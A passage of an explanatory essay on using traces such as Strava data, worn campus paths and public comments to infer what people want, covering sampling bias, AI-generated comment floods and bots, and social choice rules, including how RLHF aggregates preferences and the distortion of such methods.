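Phones and apps can record movement on any surface, but only for people who carry and use them. *Bias and precision of crowdsourced recreational activity data from Strava* compared data from Strava, an app for recording exercise, with observations and questionnaires in Oslo. Strava activities made up 2.5 percent of all recreational activity in the city in 2016 and 5.7 percent in 2020. Compared with the people observers saw, the app overrepresented cyclists by 8 percent, men by 15.7 percent, and people aged 35 to 54 by 20.4 percent. Walkers who used it also tended to have higher incomes and more education.

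Strava nevertheless accounted for 90 percent of the variation in activity between places in monthly summer data. It accounted for 51 percent of the variation over time, and did worse in winter and over single days or weeks. Even a small, skewed sample can show which places are busy if different groups use much the same routes. It could still miss a path used mainly by children, and a high overall score would not rule this out, because one such path hardly affects the total.

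The growth of the app can also look like growth in activity. Even if the same number of people had been out in Oslo every year, the number of Strava records would have more than doubled between 2016 and 2020. Coleman et al. (2026) used five years of Strava data from two counties in the northeastern United States, and noted that young men tend to be overrepresented in such data. They found more recreational cycling among older people as electric bikes became common, and took this as a sign of better access. Older people may well be cycling more, but they may also have become more likely to record their rides. Counts of riders by age would help distinguish these explanations.

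Klein, Willberg and colleagues (2026), in *A global framework to estimate urban spatial cycling patterns*, tested Strava's public heatmap against official cycle counts in 29 cities. They mainly used rank correlation, which is 1 if the map and the counts put all the locations in the same order. For the raw map, it was below 0.4 in about half the cities. One reason is that Strava adjusts the brightness of each area to its surroundings, so a bright street in a quiet suburb may carry far fewer cyclists than an equally bright one in the centre. Klein and colleagues corrected for this with the number of mapped points of interest, such as shops and services, around each location:

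weighted value = brightness × (points of interest nearby / highest such number in the city)

When "nearby" meant within three kilometres, the average correlation rose from 0.45 to 0.80 in European cities and from 0.28 to 0.61 in North American ones. Even with the weighting, the correlation was only about 0.3 in Austin, Bakersfield and Christchurch.

The weighted map is a useful guide to where cyclists are concentrated in most of these cities. But the weighting could make some cyclists even harder to find. A poor district on the edge of a city may have few Strava users and few shops, and volunteers tend to map outlying places less completely. The formula would then lower the district's estimate for reasons largely unrelated to how many people cycle there. Klein and colleagues found that their method worked better in cities where cycling was more common, and they advise planners to treat the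 results as rough categories.

Official counts have gaps too. *Let's Talk About Representativeness* (2025), a comparison of cycling data sources, concludes that automatic counters show daily and seasonal changes well but cover too few places to represent a whole area. App data can be only a rough guide to attendance, even at a single place. When a UK government case study used Strava data to predict attendance at Edinburgh's parkrun, a weekly public run, the correlation was 0.49, so the data accounted for only about a quarter of the variation.

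Apps for reporting problems raise similar difficulties. Boston's Street Bump used the motion sensors in drivers' phones to detect potholes, so it could record a pothole only if someone running the app drove over it. Differences in phone ownership and app use multiply. Suppose 80 percent of drivers in one district own a suitable phone and 5 percent of those owners run the app, while in another district the figures are 40 percent and 1 percent. Then 4 percent of all drivers in the first district would run the app, compared with 0.4 percent in the second. If the roads were equally bad and traffic were equal, the first district would produce ten times as many reports.

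### Correcting for different recording rates

If an observer knows the recording rate, the basic correction is a division:

estimated number of people = number recorded / recording rate

Suppose an app records 40 cyclists in each of two districts. If it records 10 percent of cyclists in the eastern district and 40 percent in the western one, the east has about 400 cyclists and the west about 100. A city that divided its cycle lane money by the app's counts would give both districts the same amount, although the east has four times as many cyclists.

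The rate has to come from evidence outside the app. An interviewer could stop cyclists at random and ask whether they are recording their ride. If 5 of 50 in the east say yes, the best estimate is 10 percent, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 4 to 21 percent, which would put the number of cyclists between about 190 and 920. If 20 of 50 in the west say yes, the range is only about 75 to 145 cyclists. The estimate is therefore less certain where a smaller share of cyclists record their rides.

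A single rate for a whole district can also give the right total but the wrong mix of people. Suppose the east has 200 men, who record 15 percent of the time, and 200 women, who record 5 percent of the time. The app would record 30 men and 10 women. Multiplying both numbers by ten gives the correct total of 400, but as 300 men and 100 women. Dividing each number by that group's own rate gives 200 of each.

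Researchers can extend the correction to places without counters. *Spatial Analysis of Bicycling Ridership Patterns From Bias Corrected Crowdsourced Data* (2025) combined Strava data with official counts, land use, and social and economic data to map cycling across Orange County, California. The estimates for places without counters are reliable only to the extent that cyclists there record their rides at similar rates to comparable cyclists near counters.

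Weighting cannot recover a group whose rate of leaving traces is zero. Wheelchair users will leave no tracks on the lawn whether the campus has ten of them or ten thousand. Zero tracks times any weight is still zero, and the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined.

A very low rate is almost as bad. If each of the hundred wheelchair users had a 1 percent chance of leaving a track, the planner would have a 37 percent chance of finding no tracks and estimating that there were no wheelchair users. Finding one track would lead her to the correct estimate of 100, but finding two would lead her to estimate 200.

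Even an accurate correction counts only people who make the journey, so the 400 do not include someone who leaves her bicycle at home because she is afraid of the road.

### Looking for traces that should be there

To find people with a rate of zero, the planner can start with who lives and works on the campus and estimate what traces they would leave if they faced no obstacles. Suppose a quarter of the people on campus who don't use wheelchairs visit the library beside the lawn on an ordinary day. If wheelchair users were equally interested, they would make about 25 visits a day. With their permission, she checks their cards against the library's door log and finds no visits.

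A gap that large is not due to chance, but it could still mean that wheelchair users don't care about libraries. She can check this at a second library, which has a paved route to its door. If wheelchair users make 20 visits a day there, they do use libraries, and the grass is a likely reason they don't visit the first one. Some may prefer the second library's books, so she should also ask them why they go there.

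The planner should then audit the route with several wheelchair users, starting at the bus stop. They might point out that a high kerb or a heavy library door would stop them even if she paved the grass. She should include people with manual and powered chairs, who have trouble with different things, and repeat the audit in different seasons, because a slope that is easy in June may be impossible in January.

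An audit includes only people who can get to the site. The planner can reach others by phone or at home, with help from the housing office or a disability group, and should ask about journeys they have given up as well as those they make. If she asks only about their usual route to the library, she will miss anyone who has stopped trying to go. A few interviews can show that a problem exists, but she needs a random sample of the whole group to estimate how many people have it.

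The residents need a different method because they already use the lawn. The planner could note where 50 people sit one afternoon and look for flattened grass the next morning. If she finds only two patches, about one sitting in 25 leaves a mark she can find. Multiplying the number of patches by 25 would then give a very uncertain estimate, as low recording rates do for cycling, so she would do better to count the people sitting there.

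### Traces that count for too much

Other people leave far more traces than you would expect from their numbers. Ten club cyclists who each log 30 rides a month produce 300 records, while a hundred people who each log two produce 200. Counting riders instead of rides corrects the headcount but leaves out how much more often the club cyclists use the route, so a planner should keep both numbers.

#### Organised campaigns

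An organised campaign can distort the record much more. The South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in much of Southern California, usually receives a handful of comments on an item. Before a vote in June 2025 on fees for gas-powered furnaces and water heaters, it received more than 20,000 opposing comments through CiviClick, a company that sells AI-powered advocacy tools. The board rejected the proposal 7 to 5, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*.

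Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that the agency contacted roughly 175 of the senders and only five answered. Two confirmed that they had sent a message and three said they had not. These answers are a reason to doubt the comments, but they are too few to estimate how many were false. Even if the five were a random sample, the share of false comments could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. The agency would have needed nearly a hundred answers to get within ten percentage points, and people who answer such an inquiry may not be typical.

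The title of the Government Technology article is stronger than its evidence supports. Agency insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the vote, but it is unclear how the campaign used AI. The board also faced a federal prosecutor's threat of a legal challenge, and the campaign's organiser said almost 40 local governments opposed the rules. Many who spoke against the rules at the board meeting were worried about cost. So the opposition was real, but the emails were a poor measure of its size. CiviClick's chief executive said the campaign had reached out to over half a million people. Even if every email was genuine, about 96 percent of those people did not send one.

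As residents of Knoxville, Tennessee, turned against the camera company Flock, the company got help from a nonprofit that uses AI to rally public support. *Facing Outraged Residents, Flock Got Help From Group That Uses AI* (Sledge, 2026) reports that critics accuse the nonprofit of astroturfing, which means making an organised campaign look spontaneous.

Many messages written with AI come from real people. Kommersant (2026), summarising a report in *The Guardian*, quotes a Labour Party caseworker in Britain who said AI had helped to write half of the emails the team received. Researchers call the practice of swamping public bodies with AI-generated requests "agentic flooding". If a resident uses a chatbot to complain about the lawn, the planner should still count the complaint as one person's wish. A long letter used to be some evidence that the writer cared, much as a long detour is evidence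 that a walker wants to avoid something, but the length and polish of a complaint no longer show that the resident took much trouble over it.

#### Automated accounts and AI agents

Digg, a news website that ranked stories by users' votes, reopened to the public in January 2026 and closed again two months later. 9to5Mac's *Digg shuts down two months after highly anticipated return* quotes Digg's chief executive, who blamed AI agents and automated accounts. He also wrote that Digg could never have won by offering an alternative to established sites, so bots may not have been its only problem. But the company had banned tens of thousands of accounts and still could not trust the votes, so a count of them would have been poor evidence of what people wanted to read.

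Page views are no more reliable. According to slides from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, bots accounted for 35 percent of its page views in 2025. That May and June, Wikipedia's human visitors seemed to increase sharply, with much of the extra traffic coming from Brazil. The foundation then improved its bot detection and re-examined the records from March to August. It attributed much of the rise to bots that imitated human visitors, heise online reported. Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media* adds that human visits had in fact fallen by about 8 percent.

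Removing all automated visits would lose some people's preferences, because an AI agent may be acting for a person. If a student asks an agent to find a quiet place to study and it opens 40 web pages, those page views all come from one wish, so counting each of them would exaggerate it.

#### Checks that keep people out

Measures against fake comments can also deter people who already leave few traces. Kelly Hickler, a planner, told Planning Magazine that online commenting helps people with disabilities, caring responsibilities or shift work to take part, but that intrusive checks may put some of them off. She suggests asking for something simple, such as a ZIP code. This would protect privacy better than a full identity check, but an organised campaign could easily supply ZIP codes. A California bill introduced in February 2026 would let public agencies ignore AI-generated comments, but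 the agencies would still need a way to recognise them.

The campus planner has an easier task because she knows who belongs to the campus. She could send each of the thousand people a single-use code and let them answer online, on paper or by phone. Bots without a code couldn't add to the count. If she recorded which codes went to which group, she could see who had not replied. If only 15 of the hundred wheelchair users answered, she could phone the other 85 before deciding what to build.

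## Combining conflicting preferences into one decision

Suppose the planner has heard from everyone, including the people who left no trace, and believes their answers match what they want on reflection. The three groups still disagree, and she can afford only one project. She can pave the students' diagonal (A), pave an accessible route around the edge of the lawn that links the bus stop, the hall and the library (B), or leave the lawn as it is (C).

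### Counting wear as votes

She could have skipped the interviews and paved the most worn strip. That would also have been an aggregation rule. It would have counted each crossing as one vote, giving frequent walkers the most say and the residents and wheelchair users none. Two people who cross equally often would have counted the same, even if one would hardly miss the shortcut and the other needs it to get from a job to a lecture on time.

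Counting trips has some merit, because a path saves time on every trip and the people who walk most often gain the most from it. But trip counts can't measure how much the residents enjoy the grass, because that enjoyment doesn't come from walking across it.

*Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) makes a similar point about language models that recommend a single option to two people with different tastes. A model may correctly apply any of several aggregation rules when told which one to use. When no rule is specified, its recommendation still combines the two people's ratings in some way, and it is unclear who had the authority to choose that way. The same is true of a planner who sends out the paving crew without thinking about a rule.

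### Five rules for one lawn

Suppose the interviews allow the planner to score the options on one scale:

| Group | A: pave the diagonal | B: accessible edge route | C: leave the lawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 students | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 300 residents | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 100 wheelchair users | 1 | 10 | 0 |

The edge route takes students a little longer than the diagonal, but it keeps the middle of the grass intact for residents. Wheelchair users starting at the hall could use a paved diagonal, but only the edge route would get them from the bus stop to the library.

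| Rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choices | 600 | 100 | 300 | A |
| Pairwise majorities won | 2 | 1 | 0 | A |
| Borda count | 1,300 | 1,100 | 600 | A |
| Sum of utilities | 1,900 | 2,800 | 900 | B |
| Utility of the worst-off | 0 | 2 | 0 | B |

Pairwise majority puts each pair of options to a vote. A beats B by 600 to 400 and beats C by 700 to 300. The Borda count gives an option two points for each person who ranks it first and one point for each person who ranks it second, so A gets 1,200 points from the students and 100 from the wheelchair users.

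Moving from A to B lowers the students' total by 600 units and raises the residents' total by 600. These changes cancel out, so B would have a higher total than A if the wheelchair users preferred it by any amount. Whether B has the highest total therefore depends much more on whether two units for a resident are worth as much as two units for a student than on the wheelchair users' score of 10.

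### What each rule needs to know

| Rule | What the planner must know | What traces can supply |
|---|---|---|
| First choices | Everyone's favourite option | The favourite existing route of people who leave marks |
| Pairwise majority and Borda count | Everyone's full ranking | Part of a ranking, if records link one person's trips |
| Sum of utilities | The size of everyone's gains and losses, on a common scale | One person's gains compared with her own other gains, if records link her trips |
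| Best for the worst-off | How well off everyone would be, on a common scale | Nothing reliable |

Traces don't provide enough information to apply even the simplest rule for combining preferences. The edge route doesn't exist yet, so footprints can't show whether anyone prefers it to the diagonal.

The last two rules need different kinds of comparison, because the planner must know how well off people were to begin with to help the worst-off, but not to add up gains. Suppose the residents and wheelchair users would each be 5 units better off than the table shows, whatever the planner built. Every total would rise by 2,000, so B would still have the highest. But the students would now be the worst-off, with 3 under A and 2 under B, so the planner would switch to A under the last rule.

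### Arrow's theorem

Rankings are much easier to collect than utilities, so the planner might hope for a good rule that uses only rankings. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no such rule meets five modest conditions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* sets them out, the rule must

- cope with any rankings that people might have
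- respect unanimous preferences
- not simply follow one person whatever the others want
- compare two options using only people's rankings of those two
- always produce an ordering, never a cycle.

The Borda count breaks the fourth condition. Suppose a contractor offers a cheaper surface for the edge route, and everyone ranks this version just below B. With four options, a first place earns three points, a second place two and a third place one. B now scores 2,100 and A scores 1,900, so B wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B.

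Comparing options in pairs by majority vote can produce a cycle instead of a consistent ranking. Suppose 400 people rank the options A, B, C, another 300 rank them B, C, A, and the last 300 rank them C, A, B. A beats B by 700 to 300, B beats C by 700 to 300, and C beats A by 600 to 400. Whichever option a planner builds, a majority would prefer another.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that cycles become almost certain in preferences over language model answers as more people take part. Cycles are less of a concern for a planner with three options, because fewer than one in ten large groups would have one even if every ranking were equally likely.

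A decision rule can avoid the theorem's result by using more information than rankings. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, call richer information about well-being the most promising way to avoid it. Rules that add up utilities and rules that help the worst-off both use such information.

### Comparing one person's gain with another's

Arrow rejected this solution, holding that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*). No instrument can check whether a resident's unit of utility is as large as a student's, and Arrow's view has the advantage of keeping planners from presenting their own sympathies as measurements.

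But a planner who refuses to compare people's gains and losses cannot say that getting into the library at all matters more to a wheelchair user than a small gain in convenience matters to a student. Nearly everyone makes judgements like this, and they are often reliable when the difference is large, but much less so when the planner has to decide whether a resident's loss is 1.5 times a student's.

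#### Giving everyone the same scale

Relative utilitarianism avoids judging anyone's feelings by rescaling each person's utilities so that their worst option scores 0 and their best scores 1, then adding up the scores. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) examines the principles behind this rule. In the lawn example, A would score 610, B 700 and C 300.

B still wins, but only while C is on the list. If the planner drops C, which would have come last anyway, each person has only a best and a worst option, and A wins 600 to 400. The scale depends on which options are listed, so whoever writes the list can affect the result.

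Rescaling also makes people with little at stake count as much as people with a lot at stake. The wheelchair users' 10 and the students' 3 both become 1. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a related method for setting priorities in heart transplantation, which rescales each stakeholder's weights to the same overall size and then averages them. This is sensible when stakeholders are advising on other people's care and should have an equal say, but it is harder to defend when some of them will be shut out of the library.

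#### Detours as a measure of intensity

Effort seems to be a common scale that traces could provide for comparing the strength of people's preferences. Suppose a resident walks round the lawn to spare the grass. If she values sparing it at v units and each minute saved at c units, she will go round as long as the detour adds less than v/c minutes. A longer detour therefore suggests a stronger wish to spare the grass.

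Suppose two residents would each accept 4 units of burden to spare the grass. An extra minute's walk is 1 unit of burden for the first resident, so she accepts detours of up to four minutes. The second has a bad hip, so an extra minute is 4 units for her, and she accepts a detour of only one minute. A planner who judged how strongly people care by the length of the detours they accept would give the first resident four times the weight of the second, although they care equally. Wheelchair users who can't make the journey by any route would get no weight.

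More observations wouldn't fix this, because a person's route depends only on the ratio of v to c. Someone who cares twice as much makes the same choices as someone who finds walking half as hard. The planner can reduce the problem by comparing people who find walking about equally hard. She could also decide that a minute counts equally for everyone, since everyone has the same number in a day. But that would be a judgement about fairness, and the detours are no evidence for it.

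### Pooled comparisons and the Borda count

AI developers also have to combine people's preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people repeatedly pick the better of two answers from a language model. A program pools their choices, usually without using the record of who made them, and gives each answer one score. The developers then train the model to produce high-scoring answers.

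The standard way to fit the scores is with the Bradley–Terry model, which is the Boltzmann formula applied to two options. It assumes that everyone shares one set of scores and that disagreement is random error.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when people disagree, the fitted scores rank the options by Borda count, which is the share of comparisons each option wins against a random opponent. The proof assumes plenty of data, evenly spread comparisons, and a separate score for every option.

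The program's best-fitting scores predict as many wins for each option as it actually had. An option with a higher score has a better predicted chance against any given opponent, so the option with the most wins gets the highest score.

Suppose everyone in the lawn example compares all three pairs and answers according to their ranking. A wins 65 percent of its comparisons, B wins 55 and C wins 30. The fitted scores are about 1.0, 0.7 and 0. A system trained on these scores would pave the diagonal (A), even though B has the highest total utility.

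Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out, which saves most users a little time but may keep a few low-income students from going to college.

Pooling ranks options by average utility if people's disagreements follow the same random pattern for every option. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover that ranking from pooled comparisons alone. For example, if B were worth 1.1 to each wheelchair user instead of 10, the answers on the lawn would be the same.

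*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) extends the Borda result to direct preference optimisation, a method that trains the model on the comparisons without first fitting separate scores.

#### Compromises, copies and shared features

Borda and majority rule agree on the lawn, but they don't always. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank red first, then green, then blue, while three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue beats every other colour by three votes to two, yet red wins the Borda count by 7 to 6. The paper treats this as a fault, but red is also a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last and two people rank blue last. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable options over ones with deep but narrower support,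 which can also mean favouring bland answers.

The Borda count's sensitivity to near copies is a bigger problem for language models than for lawns, because a model may word the same answer in dozens of ways. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that resemble many others, but how well it works depends on the designer's measure of resemblance.

Real reward models also depart from the theorem, because they score answers by shared features instead of giving each answer its own score. Halpern and colleagues explain that such a model can rank answer A below answer B even when everyone prefers A. Changing a feature's weight to correct that pair would make the model worse on many other pairs.

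### How far pooling can fall short

The best option on the lawn has a total of 2,800 and the Borda winner has 1,900, a ratio of about 1.47. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) defines a method's distortion as the largest value this ratio can take in any population.

According to *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025), any rule that always picks a single winner has unbounded distortion if nothing is assumed about utilities. The best rule for a large group would then be to choose an option at random. Gölz and colleagues get a more useful answer by assuming that people follow the Boltzmann formula and so sometimes pick the option they like less.

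These slips provide information about how strong people's preferences are. On the lawn, students would sometimes choose B over A, because they lose only one unit by doing so, while wheelchair users would almost never choose A over B. If everyone answered this way, B would win about 62 percent of its comparisons and A about 57 percent, so the Borda count would select B. If people were more consistent, as though all the utilities were twice as large, A would lead again, by 61 percent to 60.

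Gölz and colleagues put utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and use β for how consistently people choose. If each person answers only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

For β = 5, this is about 2.5. With that β, a person choosing between options worth 1 and 0 to her picks the better one 99.3 percent of the time.

The proof uses a small minority with a strong preference. Suppose 2.5 percent of people get 1 unit of utility from a special option and nothing from any other, while everyone else gets nothing from the special option and 0.01 from each of the others. At β = 5, the minority almost always choose the special option, and the majority choose almost at random but slightly favor the others. These effects cancel, so every option wins half its comparisons. An observer therefore can't tell which option is special, even though its average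 utility is about two and a half times that of the others.

In *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, Alipour and Goyal (2026) proved that the Borda count's distortion is at most twice that minimum. For β = 10, this lowers the known limit from 25 to 10. They also found that rules using only first choices do much worse, because the loss can grow with the number of options. This is a problem for anyone relying on worn paths, which at best record people's first choices.

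RLHF can produce far higher distortion than the Borda count. Developers usually limit how far training can move a language model from its earlier version, and Gölz and colleagues found cases where the distortion under such a limit grows exponentially with β. They also found that another method, Nash learning from human feedback, always achieves the minimum distortion. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in a vote, on average. In the cycle of 400, 300 and 300 people, it would choose A 40 percent of the time, B 20 percent and C 40 percent.

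But this guarantee covers only the worst case. If everyone on the campus answers according to their ranking, A beats both other options by majority vote, so Nash learning chooses A too and falls just as far short as the Borda count.

The planner would gain more by asking better questions. Halpern and colleagues review work showing that, under fairly mild conditions, asking each person for two comparisons instead of one can be enough to identify the mix of preferences in a population. How long people take to answer can also indicate how strongly they hold a preference, although some people are just slow to decide.

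#### Methods for diverse groups

Other methods try to keep disagreement visible. Siththaranjan and colleagues replaced the single score for each option with a range of scores. They tested this on comparisons that mixed two aims, being helpful and avoiding harm. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25 percent of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. The figure fell to 13 percent when they judged each answer by the low end of its range.

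A separate range for each option doesn't show whether the same people lose every time. If half the campus dislikes each of two projects, it might be the same half or two different halves. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues therefore keep whole reward functions, so that each can represent a group across many decisions. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) also uses a set of reward functions, but warns against methods that first sort people into clusters, because real groups may be unstable and hard to identify.

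When people's groups are known, the method in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives different people different mixtures of answers. It extends the guarantee of Nash learning to every group on a list, even if the groups overlap. In a test with ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. The guarantee is weaker for small groups, because fewer of their members appear in the data.

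People can drink different coffees, but everyone on the campus gets the same lawn, so the planner still needs a rule.

### The case for majority rule and total welfare

Majority rule has advantages when there are two options. Everyone has the same say, the planner doesn't have to judge how strongly anyone feels, and nobody can gain by lying. If she instead added up the utilities people reported, a student could exaggerate and claim that the diagonal was worth 3,000 units.

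The Borda count can be manipulated in a subtler way. If the residents falsely ranked B above C, B would rise to 1,400 points and beat A. The students could respond by falsely ranking B last, and A would win again. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) proved that, within their model, people have no reason to lie if each question is settled by counting which side people take. Exaggerating a preference has no effect under that rule because only its direction is counted.

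The case for total welfare is that the size of gains and losses matters. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the thousand people on the campus could expect 2.8 units from B and 1.9 from A. Wojtowicz and colleagues also cite a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which says that if a group's preferences are consistent under risk, and the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, then its preferences must be a weighted sum of its members' preferences.

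*The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses this theorem to justify adding up users' utilities in RLHF, but notes that the theorem concerns choices between gambles, while RLHF deals with definite outcomes. The theorem also doesn't determine how much weight each person should get, so the problem of comparing utilities across people remains.

For this lawn, B seems better. Majority rule would give each student a slightly quicker walk, worth one unit, and leave a hundred people with no way from the bus stop to the library. But choosing the option with the higher total can also harm a small group. If there were only 100 residents and ten wheelchair users, A would total 1,810 and B only 1,500, so A would be chosen even though each wheelchair user would lose nine units and each student would gain one.

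### Protecting minorities

#### Rights

A right removes some options before anyone compares the rest. If everyone on the campus has a right to reach the library, A and C are ruled out, however many students prefer A. Rights take account of why people want something, which a table of utilities leaves out. Edelman and colleagues object that preferences record what people choose but not their reasons, so a serious claim and a matter of taste can look alike. The planner might reasonably treat a need to get into the library differently from a wish for a quicker walk, even if both had the same score.

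A softer version sets a minimum utility for each person, then chooses the option with the highest total utility among those that meet the minimum for everyone. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that this amounts to giving extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below the minimum. In the example with ten wheelchair users, a minimum of 2 selects B, as would counting each wheelchair user four and a half times.

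Wojtowicz and colleagues tested such minimums on the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared language model answers. Maximizing total welfare, using RLHF, and letting a randomly chosen person decide each left some people worse off than if the model had picked answers by coin toss. A minimum prevented this, but average welfare fell as the minimum rose, mostly because satisfying a few people meant giving others answers they liked less.

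The main objection to rights is that cost, since a strict right holds even if protecting one person takes the whole budget. Rights can also conflict. A right to unbroken turf would rule out B as well, and the planner could build nothing.

An essay from the Institute for New Economic Thinking describes a deeper problem that Amartya Sen found, in which rights conflict with unanimous preferences. Suppose there is one free ticket to a concert on the lawn. Ruth, a resident, would most like nobody to use it, but would rather suffer through the concert herself than let Sam enjoy it. Sam, a student, would most like to see Ruth suffer, and his second choice is to go himself. If Ruth has the right to decide whether she goes, "nobody" beats "Ruth". If Sam has the right to decide whether he goes, "Sam" beats "nobody". But both prefer "Ruth" to "Sam", so the three options form a cycle. Most people would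 say that the planner should respect the rights and ignore the spite, but that would overrule a unanimous preference.

#### Proportional choice

If the planner can build several things, she can divide them among the groups. Suppose she has money for ten small projects. The students could win all ten by majority vote, while a proportional rule would give about six to the students, three to the residents and one to the wheelchair users.

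*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) connects this idea in AI with voting theory, which has a standard called justified representation. Under this standard, if a thousand people choose ten projects, any group of at least 100 who all approve of the same project must include someone who approves of at least one of the chosen projects. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (2026) proposes similar standards for choosing a few rankings to represent those of many people.

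The main objection is that needs don't shrink with the size of the group. The wheelchair users only just qualify for one project, but they might need a dropped kerb, a paved route and an automatic door, each useless without the other two. With five projects, the threshold would be 200 people, and they wouldn't be guaranteed even one.

#### Helping the worst-off first

Maximin is the rule that selects the best result for the worst-off. It doesn't depend on a minority's size, which makes it attractive when a small group might lose nearly everything. Even the choice of which questions to ask can lead to such a loss. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) proves that a system that can ask only a limited number of questions can maximise average utility and leave one group with almost nothing, although different questions would have met every group's minimum.

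But maximin considers only the worst-off person, so it can give one person a veto. Suppose the edge route would pass one resident's window, so that B is worth −1 to her instead of 2. The total for B falls only from 2,800 to 2,797, but the lowest utility under B is now −1, compared with 0 under A and C. A planner using maximin would have to reject B, and a hundred people would remain shut out of the library to spare one resident some noise.

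A narrower guarantee avoids this. The planner could consider only the options that let everyone reach the library, and choose the one with the highest total. She would then build B, and could spend a little more on a hedge in front of the window.

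## Acting on traces and checking the result

The planner chose the edge route using interviews and a table of utilities. Planners on real campuses have often had little evidence beyond the state of the grass. Some of the popular stories about what they did next are hard to trace to anyone who was there.

### How designers have used traces

In *Inquiry by Design* (1981), the sociologist John Zeisel gave designers a checklist of four kinds of physical traces: by-products of use, adaptations for use, displays of self, and public messages. The students' strip is a by-product. Zeisel also counted missing traces as by-products, which would include the unmarked ground between the bus stop and the library. A plank laid over a puddle is an adaptation, a flag in a hall window is a display of self, and a hand-painted "keep off" sign is a public message. An adaptation is often better evidence of an unmet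 need than wear is, because somebody took the trouble to change the place. But one person can lay a plank, so an adaptation is poor evidence of how many people have the need.

The architect Christopher Alexander relied on asking people. The University of Oregon adopted his approach in 1973 (University of Oregon, *Campus Planning*), and he described it two years later in *The Oregon Experiment*. *Alexander visits the Oregon Experiment* (Bryant, 1994) explains that the students and staff who would use a building were to design it with an architect's help. Every year the university was also to poll people's feelings about nearly every part of the campus, which Alexander called a diagnosis, publish the results and use them to guide repairs.

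Bryant, a critic of the University of Oregon's administration, reports that the annual diagnoses had stopped by 1994 and that campus planners blamed a lack of resources. The university's current plan, set out in *Process and Participation* (2025), still provides for user groups and periodic diagnosis, but the committee that reviews projects can only advise the president.

Alexander's return to Oregon in 1991 went badly. The university had decided to demolish some cheap student housing, and it put several residents in the group designing the replacement with him. They feared higher rents and argued for the cheapest possible construction. The group had no power over the decision to demolish, so the residents' advice on how to build the replacement didn't establish that they wanted it built.

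#### Which stories have a source

Michigan State University is the usual example of letting people walk first and paving afterwards. Pop-Up City's *Elephant Paths* calls this a conscious choice by the campus's designers, and Wallace and Berdahl date it to an expansion in the 1960s. *Desire paths* (2023), from the university's student newspaper, The State News, reports that architects of the early campus had little concrete or paving to work with, so students wore their own routes, which the university later paved. Old maps and aerial photographs confirmed to the newspaper that sidewalks had followed the paths, but they can't show what anybody intended. Both explanations may be true, for different parts of the campus.

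Steve Troost, the campus planner, told the newspaper that designers now lay sidewalks where they expect people to walk. He said it would be "a lawsuit waiting to happen" if they waited for ruts and twisted ankles.

Other universities describe paving worn paths without claiming to have planned it. The caption to Ohio State University's *View of Oval from Armory, 1899* says that students' dirt paths became the basis for today's sidewalks. 99% Invisible's *Least Resistance* names Virginia Tech among the universities that reportedly waited to see where people walked. But Virginia Tech's *Dirt paths on Drillfield to be paved* (2014) says that the paths across its central field were never a planned feature, and that the university was paving three of them because people tracked mud into buildings. Deliberate waiting does seem to happen. A reader of the 99% Invisible article recalls working at a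 small Pennsylvania college that built dormitories in 1974 and waited a year before pouring the walkways, and being surprised that the paths weren't straight.

The story about Finland is less well supported. 99% Invisible reports that city officials there record where people walk in parks after the first snowfall and use the results to plan trails, but it names no city, official or document. Another source cited for the story is a 2011 planning application for a development in London. In *Desire paths and the memory of crosswalks*, a resident of Turku describes seeing the city turn a shortcut across a park into a gravel path, but only guesses that winter footprints prompted the change. No Finnish city seems to have published an account of the practice. The method could be good, because snow hides old paths, but the story is not evidence that it has worked.

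#### Pave the cowpaths

The World Wide Web Consortium, which develops web standards, included a similar rule, "Pave the cowpaths", in a 2007 draft of its design principles for HTML, the language of web pages. Under this rule, when many page authors already do something, standard-writers should consider adopting it before they forbid it or invent a replacement. For example, authors had been adding a slash to certain tags, and allowing the slash did no harm.

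The word "consider" leaves room for judgement. Page authors make these cowpaths, while a blind reader who needs a page to work with a screen reader leaves no mark on its code. Another principle in the same draft addresses this by putting users ahead of authors when their interests conflict.

99% Invisible quotes the usability engineer Carl Myhill, who argues that desire lines reveal users' purposes more directly than focus groups do. That is plausible for people who can improvise, like the Twitter users who invented the hashtag, which the company later built into its software, but much less plausible for people who have had no chance to.

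### Who uses a path, and who keeps using it

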